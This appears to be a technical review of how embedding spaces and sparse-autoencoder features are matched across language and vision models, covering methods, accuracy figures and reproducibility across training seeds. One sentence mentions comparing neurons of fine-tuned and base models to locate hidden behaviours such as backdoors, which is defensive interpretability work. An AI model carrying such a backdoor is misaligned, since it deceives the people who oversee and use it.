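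Accuracy is more informative than cosine similarity. When matching GTR embeddings to E5, optimal transport and vec2vec had the same average cosine, 0.83, but the right text ranked 3,888th on average with optimal transport and about third with vec2vec. A wrong match can have a high cosine because all of a model's embeddings share a large common component. Dar estimates that the mean vector accounts for roughly 30–70% of an embedding's length.

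The translators also worked well on most tweets, but much worse on medical records, where accuracy between different backbones was 1–60%. Accuracy to and from CLIP's text embeddings ranged from zero to 72%. Where translation works, the translated vectors can reveal information about the original texts.

Training is also unstable. Between two related models, 14 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within ten passes through the data, but only 3 of 15 did between two unrelated ones. Jha and colleagues report the best of several runs, but someone without pairs might not know which run is best. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* instead reports average FOSCTTM, the fraction of samples closer than the true match, which is 0 for a perfect match and 0.5 by chance. Over ten pairs of text encoders, vec2vec averaged 0.41.

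### A simpler successor

Dar's mini-vec2vec replaces the adversarial training with clustering. It groups each model's vectors into 20 clusters and computes S, the table of cosine similarities between the cluster centres, for each model. Then it looks for the assignment π of Model A's clusters to Model B's that maximises

Σ S^A(i, j) · S^B(π(i), π(j))

where the sum runs over all pairs of clusters i and j. This is a quadratic assignment problem. Here is an example with three clusters and invented numbers:

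| Clusters in Model A | Similarity | Clusters in Model B | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking and gardening | 0.60 | Q and R | 0.55 |
| Gardening and tax | 0.20 | P and R | 0.25 |
| Cooking and tax | 0.10 | P and Q | 0.15 |

The best assignment matches tax to P, cooking to Q and gardening to R, and scores 0.395 if we count each pair once. Swapping cooking and tax lowers the score to 0.275, but swapping cooking and gardening lowers it only to 0.385. Noise can therefore easily swap similar topics, so Dar repeats the clustering and matching 30 times and combines the results.

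Dar then uses the matched centres as anchors, describing each text by its similarities to them, and pairs each text in Model A with the average of its 50 nearest texts in Model B. A Procrustes rotation fitted to these provisional pairs roughly aligns the two spaces. The method then repeatedly finds new neighbours and refits the rotation.

In the same 20 directions, mini-vec2vec found the right text 96–100% of the time. It used 60,000 texts, including the test texts, and ran in under ten minutes on a CPU, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a GPU. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* also tested mini-vec2vec and found an average FOSCTTM of 0.0003. Mini-vec2vec's final map is a weighted average of rotations, which is linear but not exactly a rotation. The nonlinear adapters in vec2vec are therefore evidently unnecessary for these models.

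### Images and captions

Matching a vision model with a language model is a harder test than matching two text encoders, which have similar training. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, began with ten classes of pictures. They averaged the image embeddings and the text embeddings for each class, then searched for the assignment of image averages to text averages that best preserved the distances between classes. Ten classes allow about 3.6 million assignments, few enough to check them all. Using DINOv2's image embeddings, the search matched 80% of the classes correctly on one set of pictures and all of them on another, compared with 10% by chance.

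These tests were small, and the image averages relied on class labels. When Schnaus and colleagues replaced the labelled classes with clusters found automatically, their best classifier named 51% of pictures correctly. They also matched sets of up to about 40 classes with high accuracy, but they used the correct matches to choose classes that the two models represent similarly, so the result shows only that some sets of this size can be matched.

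*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* extended the approach to tens of thousands of individual images and captions, with no caption in the data belonging to any of the images. Its method, GeoWarP, starts from matched clusters, then alternates between finding the best rotation for the current matching and the best one-to-one matching for that rotation. Across 21 pairings of a vision model with a language model, the average fraction of samples closer than the true match (FOSCTTM) was 0.154. With 40,504 test captions, this means that an average of about 6,200 captions were closer to an image than its own caption was. CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs, scores 0.0006. GeoWarP's matches usually get the broad kind of scene right but not the details, which is consistent with the coarse agreement between images and text found in neighbour scores.

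GeoWarP works best when the two models have a high CKA. Across seven scientific fields, CKA explained 69% of the variance in GeoWarP's success. But computing CKA requires paired inputs, so a researcher who has none can't use it to judge whether to trust the result.

### Poor searches and wrong objectives

Yin and colleagues repeated the GeoWarP experiment with five seeds for each of 21 pairs of models. They counted a FOSCTTM above 0.05 as a failure, and 68 of the 105 runs failed. They then pooled the seven vision models by running them all on the same images, joining each image's vectors into one long vector and reducing it to 768 dimensions. They did the same with three text models and searched for a single rotation between the two pools. When they carried this rotation back to the individual models, the FOSCTTM averaged 0.0099 and no run failed. The method used no image-caption pairs, but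 it did rely on all the vision models having seen the same images.

The comparison also separates two reasons for failure. In 48 of the failed runs, the original map was still clearly better than chance. In 44 of these, the map from the pools scored higher on the search's objective, so the original search had stopped at a poor solution. In 17 other failed runs, the original map was close to chance, yet it scored higher than the map from the pools in 15 of them. A better search wouldn't help in those 15, because the best-scoring map is wrong.

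The same thing happened with radiology images and their captions, and with molecules and their descriptions. Both stayed at chance after pooling. A rotation fitted to the true pairs had a much better FOSCTTM (0.15 and 0.056), but it scored worse on the objective than the maps that performed at chance. The best fit between the two clouds therefore doesn't match items by meaning.

Pooling did much better on a new version of the bilingual problem. Yin and colleagues took five English and five Chinese sentence encoders and gave them unmatched sentences from TED talks. In one run, pooling matched English sentences to their Chinese translations 89.5% of the time, compared with 92.9% for a rotation fitted to known translations. Very different languages are evidently not always hard to match. Better encoders can also help. With GeoWarP's method, the text encoder that Balestriero and LeCun trained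 on different descriptions of the same scenes matched DINOv2 with a FOSCTTM of 0.018, the same as a language model 70 times its size.

### Ten pairs

When the shapes of two spaces allow more than one matching, a few known pairs can identify the right one. For the equilateral triangle, two pairs would be enough. Real spaces need more, but starting from a good matching found without pairs reduces the number. For DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B, most other methods needed 100 to 500 pairs to do as well as GeoWarP did with none.

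Balestriero and LeCun (November 2026) introduced Platonic Reasoning, which lets a language model answer questions about data such as physical simulations. They trained a text encoder on unpaired text about the subject and used ten pairs to fit a linear map from a frozen simulation encoder to the text encoder's space. For each new simulation, they retrieved the five nearest descriptions and put them in the language model's prompt. The method scored 66.2 on open questions, against 51.3 for vision-language models fine-tuned on the same ten pairs. With five random descriptions instead, the score fell to 36.4, so the map carries information about the simulation.

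The map was fitted to ten pairs, but a few hundred more were used to help choose the training method and settings. The map is crude, because a linear map fitted this way to ten pairs can only send a new simulation to a combination of the ten paired descriptions' vectors, plus a constant. Even so, the top retrieved description named the right kind of physical system for most simulations.

More pairs would improve the map only up to a limit. Balestriero and LeCun proved that no text encoder can align with the part of another model's embedding that the text doesn't predict. For example, if captions never mention an object's colour, a vision model's colour feature has no counterpart in an encoder of those captions.

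### What alignment leaves open

Even near-perfect retrieval is weak evidence that individual features match. Picking one text out of 8,192 takes only 13 bits of information, and the embeddings in Dar's experiments have 768 dimensions. After Dar subtracted the mean, the average cosine between a mapped vector and its true counterpart was only 0.49 to 0.71. Squaring these cosines gives the share of the true vector's squared length that the mapped vector accounts for, roughly a quarter to a half. The rest could include features that only one model has, or features that both have but the map misaligns.

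Unpaired methods are especially likely to miss rare features. A property present in one text out of 10,000 hardly changes the shape of the cloud of embeddings, so there is almost nothing to align it by. These methods therefore show that two spaces are similar enough in shape to be aligned, but not which individual features correspond.

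## How are individual features matched between two models?

To match individual features, researchers need a list of candidates from each model and a rule for pairing them. They first used neurons as the candidates because every network already has them.

### Matching neurons

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, then paired neurons whose activity on the same pictures was strongly correlated. Some neurons had a clear counterpart in the other networks and others had none. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues looked for neurons shared by several vision models, including models trained for different tasks.

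Results for language models were less encouraging. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) found that only 1–5% of neurons were universal across transformers trained from different seeds. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) found almost no similarity between the neurons of Pythia-160M, a transformer, and their nearest equivalents in Mamba-130M, a model that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention.

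The usual explanation is that neurons are polysemantic, so two models can mix the same features in different ways. Several studies from late 2026 dispute the premise. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about another 7% have two related jobs. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have a single or dominant role, though some are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their claim is narrower, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different inputs.

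If most neurons do represent one feature each, researchers could try to match them directly, without training an SAE on each model. But a neuron that represents one feature may not have a counterpart in another model. In Cammarata's image models, a small network may have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. He also describes neurons that grow offshoots during training, such as one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". These offshoots might differ between training runs.

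The low figures for language models are calculated from measured activity, so they don't depend on how clear each neuron's job is. But they may understate how well neurons match, because a correlation over all tokens includes weak activity that hardly affects the output. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model, its loss rose by only 2.9%.

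Matching neurons is easy when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so each neuron keeps its index. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model to find the ones behind hidden behaviours such as backdoors.

### Matching latents by activity

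Like the neurons of separately trained models, SAE latents have no common order, so researchers usually match them by activity. They run one text through both models and record how active every latent is on every token. For each latent i in Model A, they then find the latent j in Model B with the highest Pearson correlation:

ρᵢ = maxⱼ E[(aᵢ − mean(aᵢ)) · (bⱼ − mean(bⱼ))] / (sd(aᵢ) · sd(bⱼ))

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activities of the two latents on a token, E is the average over all tokens, and sd is the standard deviation. This formula needs no map between the two spaces, so it works for models with different widths or architectures.

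The rule is one-sided because the Model B latent that correlates most strongly with a given Model A latent may correlate even more strongly with another Model A latent. The table gives invented correlations between three latents from each model.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Starting from Model A, the best partner of both A1 and A2 is B1, and the best partner of A3 is B2. This matching is many-to-one and leaves B3 unmatched. Starting from Model B, the best partner of both B1 and B2 is A1, and the best partner of B3 is A3. Only A1 and B1 are each other's best partner, so a researcher who requires mutual matches keeps only that pair. A researcher who starts from Model A and drops every pair with a shared partner keeps only A3 and B2, the weakest of the three pairs.

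A one-to-one assignment uses every latent exactly once and maximises the total correlation

Σᵢ C(i, π(i))

where C is the table and π gives each latent of Model A its partner in Model B. The best assignment here pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.00. It splits up the only mutual pair. Keeping A1 with B1 gives at most 1.55, because A2 then has only weak partners left.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying them all. It finds one number for each row and one for each column such that no entry in the table is larger than its row's number plus its column's number. In the example, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.35 work for the rows, and 0.15, 0.05 and 0 for the columns. These six numbers add up to 2.00, so no assignment can score more than 2.00, and an assignment that reaches it must be the best.

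The right rule depends on what the latents represent. If A1 and A2 each detect part of what B1 detects, both should be matched to B1, and the one-to-one assignment gives A1 the wrong match. If each model really has three separate features, the one-to-one assignment makes more sense. That assignment also pairs A3 with a latent at a correlation of only 0.35, so researchers who use it need to set a minimum correlation for counting a pair as a match.

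### Matching by direction

Researchers can also pair latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, without running any text. This is valid only if both dictionaries use the same coordinates, as two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model do. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on two SAEs for a small one-layer model. They found a separate partner for every latent, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9. For two separately trained models, researchers first have to map one space onto the other, and errors in that map carry over into the matches.

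Two layers of one model are an intermediate case. Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so a direction tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, used this to match latents across the layers of Gemma 2 from the SAE weights alone. For decoder directions dᵢ in one layer and d′ⱼ in another, they looked for the one-to-one assignment π that minimises

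Σᵢ ‖dᵢ − d′_π(i)‖²

This is an assignment problem, the kind the Hungarian algorithm solves, with distances in place of correlations. In practice, the total also included the distances between encoder directions, although decoder directions alone worked about as well and encoder directions alone worked badly.

The vectors in the residual stream grow longer from layer to layer, but the decoder directions all have similar lengths. In these SAEs, a latent stays at zero until its input exceeds a learned threshold θ. To correct for this mismatch in lengths, Balagansky and colleagues multiplied each latent's decoder direction by its θ and divided its encoder weights and bias by θ, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged. The new decoder vector is what the latent adds when it's only just active, so its length reflects the scale of the layer.

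Balagansky and colleagues then gave a language model descriptions of the matched latents and had it judge whether the meanings were the same. Rescaling improved the matches, but almost no pairs had the same meaning before layer 10. The share rose in later layers. They attribute this mainly to the SAEs, which differ a lot in the number of active latents from one early layer to the next.

### Pythia and Mamba

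Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison of Pythia and Mamba using SAE latents, which they matched by activity. Both models have 768 dimensions, use the same tokenizer, and were trained on the same texts. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24, then ran a million tokens of web text through both models. For each Pythia latent, they searched the latents from all of Mamba's layers for the best match.

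The average best correlation with Mamba features was 0.74, compared with 0.76 for a second Pythia model trained from another seed and 0.81 for a second set of SAEs trained on the *same* Pythia model. So most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 remains even when the language model doesn't change, and the new architecture accounts for only about 0.02 of it. The comparison may slightly favour Mamba, because its 24 layers provide twice as many candidate matches as Pythia's 12.

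More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. These were mostly simple latents that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Such latents would almost inevitably match between two models that read the same tokens, so these matches are weak evidence about more abstract features. Complex latents mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8 with their partners. Some of these pairs responded to the same theme but were most active on different examples. Most latents with correlations below 0.2 had no recognisable meaning.

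Complex latents also have lower correlations in the comparison with the second Pythia model, which makes that comparison a useful baseline. More than 60% of Pythia's latents matched about as well in Mamba as in the second Pythia. Matched latents also tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a latent in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 usually had its partner around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. The matching rule doesn't use depth, so this is good evidence that many of the matches are real. Wang and colleagues got similar but slightly lower correlations with RWKV, another architecture.

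They also traced how Mamba continues a repeated sequence. After "A B … A", both kinds of model predict B by looking up what followed A the first time, but Mamba writes this information into its state one token later than expected. Because the rule compares activity token by token, a latent delayed in the same way will have a low correlation with its counterpart even though the two represent the same thing.

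### How many pairs survive filtering

Lan and colleagues matched latents between transformers of different sizes and generations, such as Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, or the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They also started from the highest activity correlation, but then removed any pair that

- had punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding among its most activating tokens,
- shared no keyword among the five tokens that activated each latent most,
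- had a correlation below 0.1, or
- shared a partner with another pair.

The filters can remove most of the pairs. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, 8,170 of 32,768 pairs were left after the earlier filters, and 4,796 (15%) after shared partners were also removed.

| Models | Definition of a partner | Share of latents with a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M | Correlation above 0.95 (Wang and colleagues) | Over 30% |
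| Pythia or Gemma models of different sizes or generations | Passes the filters (Lan and colleagues) | 10–30%, typically 20% |
| Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version | Passes the filters | About 50% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | Passes the filters | 7% |

The figure for Llama is probably low because the SAEs differed in size and type and the text was only 10,000 tokens long, not because of the language models, which are closely related.

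Next, Lan and colleagues tested whether the decoder directions of the surviving pairs were arranged similarly in both models. They used two scores. SVCCA is the mean canonical correlation between the main directions of variation in the two sets of decoder vectors. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the distances between latents in one model with the corresponding distances in the other. For the middle layers of the two Gemma 2 models, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same latents at random. RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004.

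The latents were paired using only their activity, so the agreement between their decoder directions is independent evidence that the matches are real. It also fits the earlier evidence that distances are less consistent across models than other relations. But random pairs are an easy baseline because their latents are unrelated. A stricter test shuffled latents within one topic. For 24 pairs of emotion latents in the Pythia models, SVCCA fell from 0.83 to 0.15. For 21 pairs of country latents in two generations of Gemma, it fell only from 0.39 to 0.17, which was not statistically significant.

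Removing shared partners usually made little difference to these scores, but for one pair of Pythia layers, it raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35.

Lan and colleagues also compared Pythia-70m with a copy whose weights were random, apart from the embedding layer. Only 1% of pairs remained, and those pairs had very low scores. The researchers had trained these SAEs on much less text than the public ones, and with SAEs trained that way, only 2–4% of pairs remained even between models with normal weights. The 1% should therefore be compared with that range rather than with the usual 20%.

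### Models of different languages

All these models share a tokenizer with their partner and were trained on similar text. A harder test would use models that were each trained on a single language. *Linguistic Universals* (Zhou and Salhan, 2025) proposes one using a suite of small models for 350 languages, which have the same architecture but no common vocabulary. The plan is to run translations of the same sentences through the models, give each latent one number per sentence, correlate these numbers across languages, and pair the latents with the Hungarian algorithm. Zhou and Salhan expected features for punctuation and numerals to appear in every language, but the paper contains no results.

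One proposed baseline wouldn't work as described. It shuffles the order of one model's latents before matching, but the Hungarian algorithm searches over all orders, so the score would stay the same. Another baseline shuffles the sentences, which does break the correspondence.

They also planned to link the pairs into clusters and call a cluster universal if it covers at least 50%, 75% or 90% of the languages. Linking pairs this way can put weakly correlated latents in the same cluster. If an English latent and a Korean latent each have a correlation of 0.8 with the same Finnish latent, their correlation with each other can be as low as 0.28.

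### Chance matches

The best of many correlations is high even for unrelated latents. If F candidates have roughly normal activity over N independent tokens, the best one will have a correlation of about

√(2 ln F / N)

With 32,768 candidates and 30,000 tokens, as in Lan and colleagues' Pythia comparison, the formula gives only 0.03. But SAE latents are usually at zero, and for those that are rarely active, this estimate is far too low.

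Suppose a latent is active on just one of the 30,000 tokens, and each of the 32,768 candidates is also active on one token, chosen at random. The probability that at least one candidate is active on the same token is about two-thirds, and its correlation would be 1. If every latent is active on three tokens instead, at least one candidate almost certainly shares a token with the first latent, which gives a correlation of about 0.33. Requiring matched latents to share top tokens won't reliably remove these pairs, because a shared token is what made them correlate. Using more text helps, because a latent that is active on three tokens in 30,000 would be active on about 100 in a million, where a single shared token adds only 0.01 to the correlation.

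Lan and colleagues got similar results with 90,000 tokens, so chance matches probably don't explain their scores for whole layers. For individual pairs, a simple safeguard is to choose the partners on one part of the text and measure their correlations on another, as de Varda and colleagues did for raw coordinates. Researchers can also shuffle one model's texts and repeat the whole search to get a null baseline for the best match.

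### Split features and different tokenizers

One dictionary may have a single latent where another has several. Suppose that Model B has one latent for the names of months, and Model A has twelve, one for each month. If every latent is either on or off, the months are equally common, and month names are rare overall, each of Model A's latents has a correlation of 1/√12, or about 0.29, with Model B's. The correlation would be 0.71 for a split into two latents and 0.5 for a split into four. Adding up the activities of the twelve latents would reproduce Model B's latent exactly, even though each one matches it poorly on its own.

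A one-to-one rule pairs the month latent with one of the twelve latents and leaves the other eleven without their true partner. A many-to-one rule gives all twelve the right partner, but any cut-off above 0.29 would still remove these matches. To detect a split, researchers can try to predict each latent from a small group of latents in the other model. Lan and colleagues didn't test for splitting, but they varied the size of the dictionaries and saw no clear trend in their scores.

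Different tokenizers cause another problem, because the correlation formula requires a value from both models at each position. If one model splits "transferring" into "transfer" and "ring", and another into "trans" and "ferring", their tokens don't line up. Researchers could take each latent's highest activity over a word, or compute one number per sentence, as Zhou and Salhan planned. But coarser units make different features harder to tell apart. Over whole sentences, a latent for "doctor" and one for "hospital" could look nearly the same. Lan and colleagues also tried matching latents by meaning alone, which doesn't require shared tokens, but this worked for only some examples.

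### Matching by effect

Even two latents that are always active together may affect their models differently. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) explains why with a formula for the average effect of a small edit:

α = E[Δ(h) · ∇F(h)]

Here Δ(h) is the change to the activation vector h, and ∇F(h) describes how the measured output, such as the log-probability of a word, responds to small changes in h. Switching off a latent with activity z and decoder direction d gives Δ(h) = −zd. Matching by activity compares only z, but the effect also depends on d and on how later layers respond to d, so a latent more strongly associated with a behaviour doesn't necessarily have a larger effect on that behaviour.

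There seems to be no benchmark that compares matching rules by their causal effects across language models. The closest work, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), uses a toy model whose true features are known. It matched SAE latents to these features by cosine similarity, then switched the latents off or steered with them and measured the change in the toy model's output. One kind of SAE reached a precision of 1.00 by cosine similarity, but according to the paper, a latent can have the right decoder direction and be inactive when the feature is present.

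A match can also have the wrong sign. The cosine rule in this work ignored signs, so it accepted a latent that pointed almost opposite to its feature, with a weight of −0.82. Steering with that latent pushed the output below zero, so the final ReLU set it to zero and the measured effect was exactly zero. To test matches between two language models in this way, researchers would have to switch off each latent of a matched pair in its own model, using the same texts for both, and compare how the models' predictions change.

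## Do the same features come back when the dictionary is trained again?

When a latent has no partner in another model, the cause may be the SAEs rather than the models. Researchers can check this by training a second SAE on the *same* model with a different random seed, so that any disagreement must come from the SAEs. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia and Mamba, most of the disagreement came from the SAEs.

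### Two seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, once by the cosine similarity of their encoder directions and once by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents met this standard. The earlier figure of 30% for Llama 3 8B comes from applying the same standard to SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP block.

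The cosines fell into two groups, one of close pairs and one of nearly unrelated pairs, so a cut-off between them makes sense. The cut-off of 0.7 is also far above chance, since among 32,768 random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given latent would have a cosine of only about 0.16 with it. But a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so two latents can count as shared when each accounts for only about half of the other's squared length.

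Training more SAEs turns up counterparts for some of the unmatched latents. With nine seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight, down from 58% with two seeds. The curve that best fitted the decline levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unique to one run even with many more seeds.

The figures also depend on how researchers train the SAE. The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU SAEs, whose training penalizes total activity, than for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest latents on each input. This may be why *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found its SAEs robust to the seed, since according to Paulo and Belrose it used ReLU and smaller dictionaries.

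Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for Gemma 2, started from the same seed. They think the matches Balagansky and colleagues found between layers of Gemma 2 probably depend on this shared seed.

### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

With two SAEs, a latent either has a match or it doesn't. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, so they could estimate how often each latent comes back. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active on each token, and only the starting weights differed. They chose one SAE as the anchor and gave each of its latents a reappearance probability:

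p̂ᵢ = (1/95) Σₖ 1[maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7]

Here dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, dⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the direction of latent j in the k-th other SAE, and 1[ ] is 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. A latent with a match in 57 of the 95 other SAEs gets 0.6.

The mean probability that a latent came back was about 0.75, but few latents were close to that value. Many came back in nearly every run, and a smaller group came back in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if its probability was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05.

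Unstable latents typically respond to letter patterns, such as words that start with "Tor" or contain "cran", while stable ones typically respond to phrases such as "so as to" or to words about peace and calm. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic explanations of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their explanations alone with 88% accuracy.

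To test how much each group matters, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off a random set of stable latents and, separately, four times as many unstable ones. The unstable set was active more often in total, since an average unstable latent is active on 0.18% of tokens and an average stable one on 0.44%. But switching off the unstable set changed the explained variance only slightly, while switching off the stable set reduced it much more. The result was similar when they put the resulting reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured its next-token loss.

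As the training data increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

### Different axes for the same subspace

A latent can fail to come back even when both SAEs have learned the same structure. For example, a model might represent the time of day as a point on a circle, with all times equally common. One SAE might learn three latents that point to midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and another might learn three that point to 4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m. Both sets span the same plane, and either can reconstruct any time by combining two neighbouring directions. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none of the latents match at a threshold of 0.7.

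Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The decoder directions of unstable latents spread over fewer dimensions than those of stable ones (an effective 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, against 80–81%). The main directions of one SAE's unstable latents also closely approximated the space of another's. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a subspace that covers 60% of the dimensions contains, on average, 60% of the squared length of a random vector. More convincingly, a classifier they trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another. The unstable latents therefore occupy a recognisable region of the space, though a much wider one than the plane in the example.

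They then built a synthetic model to check that this mechanism can produce unstable latents. It has 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in generic directions and 20 lying in one plane. Each activation is the sum of eight randomly chosen features, each with strength 1. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly. The latents for the other 20 reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, although together they spanned a similar subspace in each run.

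This fits the theory of sparse codes. When features share a plane, the theory guarantees a unique answer only if one feature is active at a time, as with the pentagon. In the experiment, the damage was mostly confined to the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

### Why 30% and 75% are compatible

A mean reappearance probability of 0.75 means that, on average, 75% of one SAE's latents have a match in another. This figure can therefore be compared with the 30% for Llama, but the two measurements differ in almost every other way.

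| SAEs | Latents | What counts as a match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MLP block (Paulo and Belrose) | 131,000 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Pythia-160M, MLP block (Paulo and Belrose) | 32,768 | The same | 42% |
| GPT-2, residual stream (Gerasimov and colleagues) | 16,384 | Any decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% |

Both teams got nearly the same set of matched latents with one-to-one matching as with many-to-one matching, which lets two latents share a partner, so this choice hardly matters here. Dictionary size and the choice of model probably matter more, but they don't explain the whole difference. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M. At layer 7, 57% of the latents were stable, so the mean reappearance probability was at least 54%, still above 42%. The remaining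 difference could come from the layer's position, the training settings or the stricter rule.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show how much a stricter matching rule can change the share of latents that count as reproduced. They compared an SAE for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 66.6% of latents, but only 2.2% also had both cosines above 0.7. With 50 million tokens, the two figures rose to 83.5% and 28.9%. Many SAEs trained on little data reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction does not show that the latents are reproducible.

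Even these figures may be too high for SAEs with different seeds. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same weights.

Some studies report the average cosine of matched latents instead of the share of latents that match. *Position* reports 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, with settings chosen to give the highest consistency. An average of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of latents match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average cosine, the share of latents with a cosine above 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose's stricter share, which makes comparison easier.

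### Useful decomposition or stable core?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. On this view, there are many good ways to divide up the space, and the seed determines which one the SAE learns. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest instead that the dictionary contains a stable core of learned features, along with latents whose exact directions are arbitrary.

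Experiments with dictionary size support the first view. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find features that are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 and added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. For example, the 1,536-latent SAE had a latent for "make sure" that had no counterpart in the 768-latent SAE.

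Other latents in the larger SAEs were combinations of simpler ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents and use two for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn a latent for each of the nine combinations and use only one for a blue square. Training favours the second solution because it needs fewer active latents, even though "blue square" isn't a basic feature.

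To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so many latents may also contain something that other latents don't share.

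The share of latents that reappear in a larger dictionary depends on the layer. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025), a study of transformers trained on molecules, found that over 80% of a small dictionary's latents reappeared in a larger one at early layers, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. At other layers, 55–65% reappeared.

Paulo and Belrose also found that many latents without a counterpart had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. But a good explanation is weak evidence that the model learned anything, so these latents may not be real features that the other SAE missed. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many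 settings, especially with larger models, the automatic explanations predicted the latents' activity about as well as they did for trained models. Text already contains sparse patterns, such as individual words, and a random network may pass these on. The latents of the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those of trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

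Reproducibility does distinguish trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had good explanations. This is the best evidence for a stable core, because it shows that the latents come back only if the network has learned something. *Position* reports that matched latents resemble each other more closely when they are active more often, with an average cosine of 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most common.

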